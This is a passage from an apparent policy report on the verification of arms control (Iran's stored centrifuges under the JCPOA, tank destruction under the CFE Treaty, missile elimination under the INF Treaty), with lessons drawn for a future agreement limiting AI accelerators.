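The United States withdrew from the JCPOA on 8 May 2018. Iran stayed within the main limits for another year, then began abandoning them in steps. On 8 September 2019 it told the IAEA that it would reinstall the pipework for two cascades at the pilot plant, one of 164 IR-2m centrifuges and one of 164 IR-4s. Iran had moved two cascades of that description to Hall B under the JCPOA. Inspectors saw the preparations the same day, according to the IAEA (2019). Iran was still installing the machines in late September, according to Murphy's Reuters report, *Iran Commits New Breach of Fraying Nuclear Deal, Expands Enrichment* (2019). By 13 November both cascades were back in place and Iran had begun collecting enriched uranium, according to a memo from the Washington think tank FDD (2019).

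Iran turned next to the main Natanz plant, where it started one cascade of IR-2m's in 2020 and gave notice of three more on 2 December (IAEA, 2021). Two months later, the first of the three, with 174 machines, was enriching uranium (Murphy, 2021, *Iran Deepens Breach of Nuclear Deal at Underground Enrichment Site*). In February, Iran told the IAEA that it planned another two. By 21 April 2021, it had installed six cascades with up to 1,044 IR-2m's in total, and two more with up to 348 IR-4s (Murphy, 2021, *Iran Adds Machines at Enrichment Plant Struck by Blast*).

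At Fordow the permitted 1,044 IR-1s had never gone into storage. They had stayed in their places, most of them with their pipework, and this made a visible difference to the speed of their return:

| Machines | Condition beforehand | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,044 IR-1s at Fordow | in place, some pipework removed | 3 days from the arrival of uranium to the first enrichment, 77 days until all six cascades were in use |
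| 328 IR-2m's and IR-4s at the pilot plant | in Hall B | at most 66 days from notice to enrichment |
| about 870 IR-2m's at the main plant | probably in Hall B | at most 140 days from first notice to installation |

In both the second and third rows, Iran installed about five or six machines a day, a small fraction of the 147 IR-1s a day it had removed. Machines and pipework take longer to connect than to disconnect. Iran also wasn't necessarily working as fast as it could, since it was raising pressure on the other parties in stages, so these figures are best read as upper limits on the reinstallation time.

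Published reports don't trace each machine in the third row to Hall B, but the store had received about 1,170 IR-2m's, enough for all six cascades. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran's Advanced Centrifuges* (2021) calls the return of the IR-2m a "build-back", in contrast to a "build-up" of IR-4s and the still more powerful IR-6s. Iran had trouble buying the materials for new IR-2m's, so its old ones were worth keeping.

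Six years after the agreement, the stored IR-1s, by far the largest group of removed machines, had served almost entirely as spares. In November 2021 Iran had 6,290 IR-1s installed, fewer than 200 above the old cap. The Institute estimated that Iran had 16,000 IR-1s in total, installed and stored, so nearly 10,000 must still have been in storage.

Their low output is the likely reason. The Institute estimates that an IR-1 in a full cascade produces 0.5 to 1.0 separative work units (SWU, the standard measure of enrichment) a year. An IR-2m produces 3.67, an IR-4 3.3 and an IR-6 about 5.25. On these figures, the roughly 1,340 IR-2m's and IR-4s that Iran stored from full cascades could produce about 4,800 SWU a year, at least 95% of what the 5,060 permitted IR-1s could. Iran reinstalled these machines first. They were only a tenth of those removed, but they were enough to about double Natanz's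 permitted capacity. If an agreement stored accelerators of several generations, the newest chips would likewise be the first to return.

Meanwhile Iran was building new machines. By mid-November 2021 it had 2,101 advanced centrifuges installed, but it had owned only about 1,400 before the agreement, so at least 700, a third of the total, had never been in Hall B. The Institute calculates that the advanced machines produced 48% more than all the installed IR-1s. The new types could also use the cascade piping and the feed and withdrawal systems that the agreement had left in place for the IR-1s. In June 2020 Iran told the IAEA that it would also clear the unusable casings and pipes from the cascade it had filled with resin and use the line for research.

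### How the inspectors lost count

While Iran was reinstalling machines, its parliament passed a law to end the additional inspections. Iran notified the IAEA of this on 29 January 2021 and stopped implementing the JCPOA altogether on 23 February. The IAEA could still visit the enrichment plants and count installed cascades until June 2025, because an older agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires inspections wherever a country handles nuclear material. An empty centrifuge in storage contains almost no uranium, so the monitoring of Hall B depended on the JCPOA alone. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency has not been able to verify compliance with the JCPOA's terms on stored machines since February 2021.

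Some cameras continued recording for more than a year, but Iran kept the data and said it would hand over the memory cards only when it returned to the agreement. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2021) warned in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* that inspectors were becoming less able to detect the movement of equipment to undeclared sites.

In 2022, Iran moved a workshop's equipment for making centrifuge parts from Karaj to Natanz. Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, reported that the machines were still under IAEA seal, so inspectors could conclude that they weren't running. At Isfahan, the IAEA depended on cameras instead, and without the recordings it couldn't confirm whether production had begun.

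In June 2022 Iran removed all the surveillance equipment that the IAEA had installed for the JCPOA. Britain, France and Germany said that nobody outside Iran now knew how many centrifuges it had, how many it had built or where they were, according to Iran International. The IAEA has since concluded that it cannot restore its continuity of knowledge about centrifuge production and inventory. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, spoke in 2023 of establishing "a new baseline" if the agreement resumed (Crisis Group). That would be a new count that relied on Iran to declare everything it has.

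By June 2025 Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges installed in 125 cascades, slightly more than before the JCPOA. Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States joined before the attacks ended on 24 June. The strikes destroyed or disabled all the installed machines, almost 22,000 according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025). In satellite images, the IAEA saw signs of direct hits on the underground halls at Natanz, but no inspector has been inside since to check the stored equipment.

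Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on steps to resume inspections. Later that month the UN sanctions that the JCPOA had lifted came back into force, and in November Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated. The restored Security Council resolutions require Iran to suspend all enrichment, which is much stricter than the JCPOA's cap, but the IAEA can't check whether Iran has done so. After further American and Israeli attacks, which began on 28 February 2026, the IAEA told governments in June, in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), that it could provide no information on Iran's current centrifuge inventory.

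By November 2026, inspectors had still not returned to any of the sites bombed in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). They had also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the first strikes, and did not know exactly where it was. Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening its nuclear facilities, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran also asked the agency to keep information about its programme from being "disclosed, misused or exploited".

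That last request is self-serving, but it points to a weakness of storage in a hostile setting. The location and contents of a monitored store are known, so a government that fears an attack has a reason to hide its equipment. The more complete the inspectors' records are, the more useful they are to an attacker.

### Would destruction have been better?

In July 2015, before the details were settled, the Bipartisan Policy Center asked whether Iran would keep the removed centrifuges at Natanz, move them to another site or send them abroad, and whether it would take them apart. JINSA, a Washington group that focuses on Israel's security, wanted the IAEA to keep them locked up off-site. Other critics argued that Iran could shorten its breakout time by a few months or more, partly by reinstalling stored centrifuges.

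Storing the centrifuges in a separate building in Iran would probably have made little difference, because from February 2021 Iran could have refused access to that building as easily as to Hall B. Sending them abroad would have been a real obstacle, since Iran would have needed another government's consent to get them back.

By 2021 the Institute for Science and International Security was arguing that Iran's centrifuges should be destroyed. It estimated that if the agreement were revived and Iran only put its advanced centrifuges back into storage, breakout would take five to six months, not the twelve that the original deal had aimed for. That estimate covers the new machines as well as those from Hall B. The Institute had a stronger argument than critics had in 2015, because Iran had since shown that it could bring stored cascades back into use in about two months.

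Defenders of storage replied that Iran would never have agreed to destroy its centrifuges, and that inspectors would see any attempt to reinstall them. The first claim is hard to test. Iran did begin with removing centrifuges, the step it could reverse. Three days after that work started, its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said that Iran would not remove the Arak reactor core or ship out its enriched uranium until the IAEA closed its inquiry into past weapons work. Ariane Tabatabai, a specialist on the negotiations whom Davenport interviewed, called the deal a "tough sell" to conservatives in Tehran. Yet by January Iran had filled the core with concrete and cut its uranium stock to the limit. It was willing to accept some permanent losses in exchange for sanctions relief, though perhaps not 13,000 machines at once.

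The second claim held up well for five years. Inspectors knew about the first reinstallation on the day Iran began preparing for it. But *Uranium* also argued that quick detection would deter Iran, because a dash for a bomb at a declared plant would provoke a swift international reaction. Iran instead reinstalled its centrifuges openly and gradually, and UN sanctions returned only six years after it reinstalled the first cascades. The United States had meanwhile left the agreement and restored its own sanctions, so it had less left to threaten Iran with.

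Storage also let Iran take back part of what it had given up once the United States stopped keeping its side of the deal. Critics tended to see this only as a drawback, but it may be why a state agrees to storage when it must surrender equipment first and then depend on others to keep their promises for years. It also meant that the other parties stood to lose more if they broke the deal themselves, which some of them may have wanted.

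Destroying the stored IR-1s would have gained very little time, because Iran hardly used them except as spares. Destroying the 1,170 or so stored IR-2ms would have gained more, since Iran would have needed about 820 IR-6s to replace their output. Before saboteurs wrecked it in 2020, Iran's assembly centre at Natanz could in principle make a few thousand advanced centrifuges a year, so the delay might have been less than six months. The Institute puts Iran's capacity after the sabotage at several hundred a year, which makes the delay one to three years. The gain from destroying stored machines therefore depended on how fast Iran could build new ones. The IAEA found in 2020 that Iran was already making rotor tubes from carbon fibre outside its monitoring, and it lost access to the centrifuge workshops in the same month as the store.

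## Transfer, storage and destruction of tanks under the CFE Treaty

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) required its members to destroy most of the surplus weapons it covered, whereas Iran kept nearly all of its surplus centrifuges intact. By November 1995 the treaty's members had disposed of more than 47,000 tanks, guns, aircraft and other items, and inspectors from the opposing alliance had checked much of the wreckage. The members also kept some weapons in declared storage and moved many others elsewhere.

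### The ceilings

Twenty-two states signed the treaty in Paris on 19 November 1990. Sixteen belonged to NATO and six to the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance that dissolved the following year. They wanted to prevent a surprise attack or a large offensive in Europe, so they limited the five classes of weapons that an attacker would need, known as treaty-limited equipment. Each alliance had the same ceilings for the area between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains:

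| Class | Ceiling for each alliance | Most allowed in active units | NATO holdings, 1990 | Warsaw Pact holdings, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 16,500 | 24,366 | 31,713 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 27,300 | 34,228 | 41,832 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 17,000 | 20,744 | 24,754 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | no separate limit | 5,708 | 8,368 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | no separate limit | 1,594 | 1,662 |

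The holdings come from *Verification of the CFE Treaty* (Koulik and Kokoski, 1991), which also shows how each alliance divided its ceilings among its members. For example, the Soviet Union could keep 13,150 tanks and Germany 4,166. A separate rule prevented any country from holding more than about a third of all permitted weapons.

The treaty began to apply on 17 July 1992, and its members then had 40 months to get down to their limits. They had to complete a quarter of their cuts within 16 months and 60% within 28. In the first 120 days, no state could destroy weapons at more than two sites at once; the limit later rose to 20. Inspectors spent those first months checking what each state had declared, which is easier before many of the weapons have been destroyed.

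A state could reach its limits only by the methods on a fixed list. Destruction was the main one, and the others, such as converting tanks into bulldozers, were subject to quotas. The list did not include storing surplus tanks in a depot or moving them out of the treaty area.

### Weapons that left before the count

The list applied only from signature, and by then the Soviet Union had moved much of its surplus out of Europe. *The CFE Treaty*, a report by a US Senate committee, describes how the Soviet Union withdrew tens of thousands of tanks, artillery pieces and armoured vehicles to storage sites east of the Urals. American officials had predicted that the treaty would force it to destroy some 100,000 pieces of equipment, but more than half of these left Europe before the signing.

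The Soviet military wanted to avoid the treaty's destruction requirements, but the Senate report also gives more innocent reasons for the transfers. The Soviet Union was making unilateral cuts and had made bilateral agreements with Hungary, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Germany. Whatever the motives, by Koulik and Kokoski's figures the Soviet Union ended up having to dispose of 19,689 items, a fifth of the original prediction. It had to give up only 763 artillery pieces out of almost 14,000.

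The data the Soviet Union supplied at signature showed that it had also reassigned more than 6,000 pieces of equipment to naval infantry, coastal defence and other units that it treated as outside the limits. Several governments, including that of the United States, suspended ratification until the Soviet Union dealt with both problems.

On 14 June 1991 the Soviet Union pledged to cut extra weapons to make up for those in its naval infantry and coastal defence units. It also pledged to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured combat vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces beyond the Urals by the end of 1995 (*Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, 1991). This minimum of 14,500 weapons was less than 30% of those that had left the treaty area.

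The second pledge was hard to enforce because treaty inspectors had no rights east of the Urals. *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements* (Wallner, 1997) reports that Russia had carried out only about a third of it by the deadline. Russia complained that the prescribed methods of destruction cost too much. In May 1996 the other members accepted a new target date of 2000. They also agreed that, under certain conditions, Russia could leave the weapons outdoors with their hoods open until they decayed.

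The treaty did stop states from avoiding reductions by moving tanks out after signature. It calculated each state's obligation from its holdings at signature or at entry into force, whichever were greater, so a state that moved a tank out of Europe in 1991 still had to dispose of one. A state could also meet its destruction requirement only with weapons it had declared inside the treaty area at signature, so it could not bring in old tanks from Siberia and scrap those instead.

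A facility cap would have the same weakness. If some countries stayed outside the agreement, the operator of the reference campus could ship its 4,045 excess racks to one of them before the first inventory and have nothing left to store or destroy. Negotiators could calculate obligations from an earlier date, such as the day talks began. They would then need to know where the chips were on that day, which they might partly learn from sales records and satellite images.

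### Surplus that went to allies

NATO governments also moved weapons, but inside the treaty's area and under its rules, a practice they called "cascading". A state with modern surplus tanks gave them to an ally with older ones, and the ally scrapped old tanks to stay under its own limit. A state could lower its obligation in this way only if an ally either took on an equal obligation or had room for the weapons.

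Turkey received the most tanks. It had 2,823 in 1990 and a limit of 2,795, so without transfers it would have needed to scrap 28. It accepted 932 American and 85 German tanks, which raised that number to about 1,045. By the end, its tank force was slightly smaller and considerably more modern.

The United States, Germany, the Netherlands and Italy transferred 2,450 tanks, 1,274 armoured combat vehicles and 482 artillery pieces. The United States gave away 1,994 tanks, more than its obligation of 1,898. Its contractors cut up only 639 tanks, all of them old M-47s.

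Germany had to give up more weapons than any other treaty member except Russia, because it had inherited the East German army's. Wallner reports that it met a substantial part of its obligation by selling or giving weapons to NATO allies. But NATO's transfer figures list only 855 German items, about 8% of the roughly 10,300 that Germany had to give up. Either Germany transferred many more outside the NATO plan, or the share was smaller than Wallner suggests.

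Cascading worked because the treaty limited the number of tanks regardless of their quality. A cap on the number of chips would allow the same thing. An operator could send 100,000 B300s to sites that still ran H100s and scrap 100,000 H100s there. That would destroy 100,000 H100-equivalents of capacity, compared with 250,000 if the operator scrapped the B300s. A limit in H100-equivalents would remove most of the benefit of this swap.

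States sold some surplus weapons abroad because destroying them by the approved methods was expensive. Wallner says that several states reduced their obligations by declaring equipment to be awaiting export. The treaty exempted such equipment from its ceilings, but only where this fitted a state's normal practices. Wallner considers disarming Europe by arming other regions "at best a morally questionable undertaking".

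### Stored weapons still counted

The treaty provided for storing equipment at designated permanent storage sites. An alliance with the full 20,000 tanks could have at most 16,500 in active units and had to keep the other 3,500 in these sites. An alliance at its full limits for other equipment also had to store 2,700 armoured combat vehicles and 3,000 artillery pieces.

Stored tanks therefore counted toward a state's total limit, but not toward its limit on tanks in active units. A state over its total limit could not comply by putting the excess in storage, whereas Iran could under its agreement. Tanks kept in any other kind of depot counted as active.

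*Article IX*, part of an American commentary on the treaty, explains why NATO wanted this arrangement. The United States had large stocks of equipment in Germany, ready for troops who would fly in during a crisis, and it wanted to keep them. NATO also wanted fewer weapons in the hands of active units, since that would make a surprise attack harder to organise. The storage rules served both aims:

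- Each site had a continuous fence at least 1.5 metres high, with no more than three gates for equipment.
- The site could contain warehouses and workshops but no firing ranges, and only guards, operating staff and maintenance crews could be based there.
- For repairs, the owner could take out 10% of the stored items in each class or ten items, whichever was less, without telling anyone.
- For any other removal it had to give all the other members 42 days' notice, with the numbers, dates, destination and purpose.
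- No alliance could have more than 550 tanks, 1,000 armoured combat vehicles and 300 artillery pieces out on notice at one time.
- The owner had to bring them back within 42 days, unless they were going for an industrial rebuild.

The 42-day delay was a legal requirement. A tank in good repair can leave a depot in minutes, whereas Iran needed weeks to reconnect a centrifuge cascade. The rule gave other governments time to ask questions, and removing tanks without notice would itself have warned them, if they detected it.

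Monitoring was much lighter than in Iran. Under the *Protocol on Inspection* (1990), the number of inspections a state had to accept each year was 10% of its declared units, storage sites and similar locations during the reduction period, and 15% in the long run. An average storage site could therefore expect an inspection about once every ten years, and later about once every seven. Koulik and Kokoski note that the treaty provided no continuous monitoring of storage sites. They expected governments to look for violations large enough to matter militarily, since nobody could track every tank.

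That was a reasonable standard for tanks, because a few dozen missing ones would hardly change the military balance in Europe, and satellites could help spot a larger movement. Accelerators would be harder to monitor this way, because a single truck can carry racks holding several hundred chips, and satellite images don't show whether a warehouse is full. Seals and cameras, like those used in Iran, would suit accelerators better than occasional inspections.

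The commentary also covers a second, smaller store for decommissioned weapons awaiting disposal. These weapons did not count toward any ceiling, so a state could bring in new tanks before disposing of the old ones. To prevent hidden reserves, the treaty limited each state to 250 such items or 1% of its holdings, whichever was greater, at no more than eight sites. Decommissioning a weapon did not reduce the owner's obligation to destroy weapons.

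### How to destroy a tank

The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* (1990) sets the rules for destruction. The owner had to bring each tank to a declared site as a single assembled vehicle, with its hull, turret and main gun. The gun had to include its barrel, its breech (the rear end, where the crew load the shell) and its trunnions (the pins on which it pivots). According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol*, another part of the American commentary, the tank had to be assembled so that a state couldn't collect pieces of derelict tanks and present them as working ones.

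The owner could then choose among four methods for each tank. Most states chose severing, which meant cutting the tank up with torches in seven steps:

1. Remove the equipment on the chassis that operates the weapons.
2. Take off the turret.
3. Weld the breech block, which closes the gun, to the breech ring around it in at least two places, or cut through one side of the ring.
4. Cut the gun tube in two, no more than 100 millimetres from the breech ring.
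5. Cut off one of the trunnions and its mount in the turret.
6. Cut two sections out of the rim of the hull opening in which the turret sat, each spanning at least 60 degrees of the circle and measuring at least 200 millimetres from its inner edge outward.
7. Cut away the parts of both sides of the hull that hold the final drives, the gears that turn the tracks.

The third, fourth and fifth steps ruin the gun, the sixth makes it hard to fit another turret, and the seventh leaves the tank unable to move. According to the commentary, the aim is to remove a tank's firepower, mobility and armour protection.

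For explosive demolition, the owner placed charges in the gun tube, on both faces of one side of the hull and inside the turret, and fired them all at once. The blast had to crack and distort the hull and turret, split the tube and destroy at least one road-wheel mounting. For deformation, the owner made similar cuts to the gun, then had to press the hull and turret until each was at least 20% narrower. For smashing, a crane dropped a heavy steel ball until the hull had cracked in at least three places, the turret had cracked in at least one, and the gun was visibly damaged.

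Poland smashed much of its equipment by dropping an eight-ton ball on it, which was cheap and quick. It developed and patented a special pad to put the tanks on, because an ordinary surface broke up after three or four drops. No state used the other two methods, explosives and deformation. NATO countries tested explosives and got poor results, and deformation worked well only on extremely hot metal, which made it too expensive.

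Besides giving detailed instructions, the protocol sets a general requirement that owners treat weapons so as to "preclude their further use or restoration for military purposes", unless it allows otherwise. The commentary calls this provision critical, because it can settle cases that the instructions leave in doubt. Inspectors still need the instructions day to day, because anyone with a tape measure can check that a cut is within 100 millimetres of the breech ring, while two engineers might disagree about whether a damaged tank is beyond repair.

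The drafters also accounted for replaceable parts. Some artillery pieces have interchangeable barrels, so an owner who destroyed only the barrel could have fitted a spare. The rules therefore required the owner to destroy the breech too. An equivalent list for AI servers would have to name the parts that an owner can't easily buy again, presumably the accelerators and not the cabinets or pumps.

The owner could keep and use any part that wasn't on the list, such as a tank's engine or radios. For aircraft, the list included only the fuselage, because several states insisted on salvaging the wings. Unlisted parts could keep the owner's remaining weapons running, so it lost somewhat less than the full value of the weapons it destroyed. But the owner could not use a turret or any other listed part to build a new weapon.

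### Bulldozers, museum pieces and targets

A state could also convert some vehicles to civilian use. The protocol lists nine eligible types of tank and armoured vehicle and fourteen permitted purposes, including bulldozers, cranes, fire engines and ice-breaking tractors. A state could convert up to 5.7% of its permitted number of tanks, with a maximum of 750, and up to 15% of its permitted number of armoured combat vehicles, with a maximum of 3,000. If the percentage came to fewer than 150 vehicles, the state could still convert 150.

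| State | Tank limit | Tanks it could convert | Armoured vehicle limit | Armoured vehicles it could convert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 13,150 | 749 | 20,000 | 3,000 |
| Germany | 4,166 | 237 | 3,446 | 516 |
| Poland | 1,730 | 150 | 2,150 | 322 |

The two maximums match the Soviet limits almost exactly, so the negotiators probably set the quotas with the Soviet Union in mind. It had the most vehicles to dispose of, and conversion let it keep some of their value.

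Before converting a tank into a bulldozer, the owner had to remove the turret, ruin the gun in the same way as when destroying a tank by severing, and cut away the armour from the top of the front hull. Inspectors could watch this work. They had no right to watch the rest of the conversion, but they could examine the finished vehicle. If the owner abandoned the conversion partway through, it had to destroy the tank. The armed forces could not take converted vehicles back into service.

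Smaller quotas covered other uses. A state could put 1% of its permitted holdings in each class, or eight items if that was more, on static display after removing the engines or filling the engine compartments with concrete or resin. It could use up to 2.5% of its tanks as targets on firing ranges. All the quotas together would have covered about 1,200 of the 7,575 tanks that the Soviet Union had to give up, so it would have had to destroy at least five out of six.

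An AI agreement could adapt the treaty's quotas for converting tanks to civilian use by letting owners convert a small share of their chips to harmless uses such as weather forecasting. A tank converted to a bulldozer has visibly lost its turret, but an accelerator that runs weather models looks the same as one that trains language models. Unless someone has altered the hardware, it can return to training within hours.

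### Watching the work

Members had an unlimited right to inspect reductions, and the host could not refuse. A state gave at least 15 days' notice of each batch, specifying the site, equipment and method. Work on a batch took between 30 and 90 days. Inspectors could stay for the whole period and three more days, but they rarely did, because it was expensive and unnecessary.

A team usually came at the start, recorded serial numbers or marked the weapons itself, and perhaps watched one or two being cut up. The same team or another returned at the end and compared the numbers on the severed parts with its list and the site's logbook. This simple chain of custody needed two visits per batch and marks that survived the destruction.

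American teams carried out 110 such missions and formally recorded only four ambiguities, all about how the owner had presented the weapons. In October 1992, for example, Poland showed a team 43 tanks it had already taken apart and stacked. The Americans objected that the parts might have come from a collection of spares. The Poles replied that separated parts were easier to transport and smash. The team recorded the serial numbers, stayed for three days and confirmed the destruction of all 43 tanks. Poland later began to present assembled tanks.

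A harder problem arose when inspectors from the former Warsaw Pact checked destroyed equipment before NATO did. In 1993 a NATO team went to Trencin in Slovakia to check the remains of 50 armoured personnel carriers. A Hungarian team had confirmed the destruction of 44 nine days earlier, so NATO had no definite proof that those 44 had been destroyed. In similar cases the host had already disposed of the scrap. The treaty allowed this, but NATO states had assumed that each side could check the other. They responded by offering Eastern inspectors places on their own teams and sharing the results in a common database.

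Two rivals destroying accelerators could have the same dispute, since they might not accept confirmation from a third country or even an international body. An agreement could avoid this by requiring each owner to keep the debris for a set time so that any party with doubts could examine it.

Wallner counts 2,351 inspections of all kinds up to the end of the reduction period and says that, apart from isolated instances, they revealed no serious violations. But four of the poorer ex-Soviet states never carried out an inspection, and inspectors could not safely enter parts of the Caucasus, where Armenia and Azerbaijan had been fighting and their losses were impossible to verify.

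### Results and cost

By the deadline in November 1995, Wallner reports, the members had made 95% of the required reductions:

| Class | Items disposed of |
|---|---|
| Tanks | 18,295 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 17,435 |
| Artillery pieces | 9,349 |
| Combat aircraft | 2,096 |
| Attack helicopters | 249 |
| Total | 47,424 |

This is about 39 weapons a day, including 15 tanks, for 40 months. Published totals for the treaty vary because they cover different periods and activities. *Major instruments of European conventional arms control* gives about 52,000 surplus items inside the treaty's area, or 69,000 with voluntary cuts. *The CFE Treaty Is Dead* (Simonet, 2025) gives more than 72,000 items and 5,500 inspections over twenty years of implementation.

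Most of the states in the treaty would have shrunk their armies without it, because the Soviet Union had collapsed, its successors could not afford its army, and the United States was bringing its forces home. The treaty probably did change what happened to the surplus weapons. Without it, many more would have gone to depots or foreign buyers, as those beyond the Urals did.

Germany finished its reductions six months early, in May 1995, at an estimated cost of more than 100 million marks, or roughly €50 million. If that covered all 10,300 items, the average was nearly 10,000 marks each. Allies took some of the items, so the cost per weapon destroyed was higher.

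Poorer states struggled to pay for destroying their tanks. Belarus stopped work in February 1995, saying that it couldn't afford to go on and would rather sell its tanks. The NATO countries protested, but this had no effect. Belarus resumed work in October, after Germany had promised support and the first technical help had arrived, but this was too late to meet the deadline. Azerbaijan was also well over its limits, and Armenia was slightly over.

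Russia met its overall obligation west of the Urals, excluding the weapons of the disputed Black Sea Fleet, but it exceeded a separate limit on what it could station in the far north and the Caucasus. It had wanted to change that limit since before the deadline, especially after war began in Chechnya. In 1996 the other members agreed to shrink the restricted zone, which made most of the Russian weapons there legal.

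The members relaxed the treaty for Russia twice in the same month, once over the restricted zone and once over the tanks left to rust. Wallner credits an energetic Western effort with saving the treaty's essential terms. States with the most to destroy had feared that the listed methods would prove burdensome, so at their request the treaty let members approve new ones through a joint committee. An AI agreement would need a similar procedure, since its drafters can't know how people will build accelerators in ten years. But a state that is behind on its obligations could use the procedure to bargain for an easier standard, as Russia did.

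### How the treaty ended

The treaty divided Europe into two alliances, one of which no longer existed when the treaty took effect. In 1999 its members signed an adapted version with national limits. According to Graef's *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, NATO states refused to ratify the adapted version until Russia had withdrawn its forces from Georgia and Moldova, and it never came into force. Russia suspended the original treaty in December 2007. It stopped accepting inspections and provided only overall figures for its weapons.

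Russia formally withdrew from the treaty on 7 November 2023, during its full-scale war against Ukraine, and blamed NATO's enlargement among other things. NATO announced the same day that its members would suspend the treaty for as long as necessary.

Unlike Iran's stored centrifuges, the tanks cut up in the 1990s could not be returned to service when the agreement failed. The storage rules, however, were easy to undo. Once Russia stopped taking part in 2007, it no longer gave notice before removing a tank from a depot, and nobody could inspect the depot to check. Many of the weapons beyond the Urals also survived, because the 1991 pledge covered only a minority of them.

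Destroying tanks also did not prevent states from building new ones. Koulik and Kokoski point out that the treaty set no limits on manufacturing and allowed every state to modernise within its ceilings. While the treaty was in force, a state at its limit generally had to give up an old tank for each new one. After the treaty lapsed, a state could build as many as it could afford.

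## Elimination of missiles under the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their missiles of one class and never build another. It was stricter than the CFE Treaty, signed three years later, which let its members keep up to 40,000 tanks between them and replace old ones with new. By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 846 of them American and 1,846 Soviet, with inspectors from the other country watching. The ban ended in 2019, after the United States concluded that Russia had secretly built a new missile of the banned class.

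### Every missile between 500 and 5,500 kilometres

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987, and it took effect on 1 June 1988. It banned all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. A ballistic missile coasts in a high arc after its motors burn out, while a cruise missile flies on wings. Similar missiles on ships and aircraft remained legal. According to the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, the dispute over these missiles began with the Soviet SS-20, a mobile missile that carried three nuclear warheads up to 5,000 kilometres. NATO responded by basing American Pershing II and cruise missiles in Western Europe.

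The two countries had 18 months to destroy missiles with ranges up to 1,000 kilometres and three years for the rest. Harahan, in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history of the American inspection agency, gives the totals:

| Missile | Owner | Number destroyed | Last one destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-20 | Soviet Union | 654 | May 1991 |
| SS-12 | Soviet Union | 718 | July 1989 |
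| SS-23 | Soviet Union | 239 | October 1989 |
| SS-4 and SS-5 | Soviet Union | 155 | May 1990 |
| SSC-X-4 cruise missile | Soviet Union | 80 | by mid-1989 |
| BGM-109G cruise missile | United States | 443 | May 1991 |
| Pershing II | United States | 234 | May 1991 |
| Pershing IA | United States | 169 | July 1989 |

For much of the negotiations, the Soviet Union wanted strict limits only on missiles in Europe. The United States insisted on a worldwide ban because the missiles were so easy to move, as the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988) explains. The ban's worldwide scope mattered because about a third of the Soviet missiles were already east of the Urals, according to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*. It also meant that the Soviet Union couldn't save its missiles by sending them to Siberia, as it later did with its tanks.

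The treaty also listed the existing missiles by name, which avoided arguments about what each one could do. *Five Years without the INF Treaty* (2024) puts the declared maximum range of the SS-23 at 400 kilometres, below the treaty's threshold, but notes that upgrades could have increased it. Because the SS-23 was on the list, the Soviet Union destroyed all its missiles of that type. A list of chip models would similarly settle disputes about a chip that its maker had deliberately slowed down.

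Allies' missiles were harder to deal with. West Germany owned 72 Pershing IAs, for which the United States held the warheads. The Soviet Union wanted these missiles in the treaty, but the United States refused to include any third country's weapons. Chancellor Helmut Kohl resolved the dispute in August 1987 by promising to scrap the Pershing IAs once the superpowers had destroyed their own missiles. East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Bulgaria also had missiles of the banned types. Richter reports that the five allies destroyed theirs between 1991 and 2002, by their own decisions and without INF inspections. If the United States and China agreed to limit only their own AI campuses, identical chips belonging to their allies would raise the same problem.

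Because the Soviet Union had more missiles to destroy, the negotiators also had to prevent either side from gaining a temporary advantage, so they set an interim limit on warheads. By the end of the 29th month, each side's deployed launchers for intermediate-range missiles could hold missiles with no more than 171 warheads in total. That allowed 57 SS-20s, which carried three warheads each, or 171 Pershing IIs, which carried one. Similarly, a cap in H100-equivalents would allow fewer newer chips than older ones.

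### From the base to the signed record

The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* (1987) covers the destruction itself, and other parts of the treaty cover the notices and the journey. The last Pershing IIs, which the United States burned in Texas on 6 May 1991, went through these steps:

1. At least 30 days ahead, the United States told the Soviet Union where it would destroy the missiles and roughly when.
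2. The army moved the missiles to the Longhorn Army Ammunition Plant. The treaty allowed 25 days for such a journey and required a report within 48 hours of its end.
3. The Soviet Union gave at least 72 hours' notice of its inspectors' arrival. Eighteen of them flew to Washington on 4 May, and American escorts took them to Texas.
4. Immediately before the work began, an inspector confirmed and recorded the type and number of the missiles. For a missile in a closed launch canister, the inspector could ask to look inside.
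5. An inspector checked that the rocket stages carried no instruments for collecting data, then kept them in continuous view until they had finished burning.
6. Workers crushed or flattened what was left of the motors.
7. An American representative and the Soviet team leader signed a record of the type and number destroyed.
8. The United States sent a final notice within 48 hours, and both sides updated their totals.

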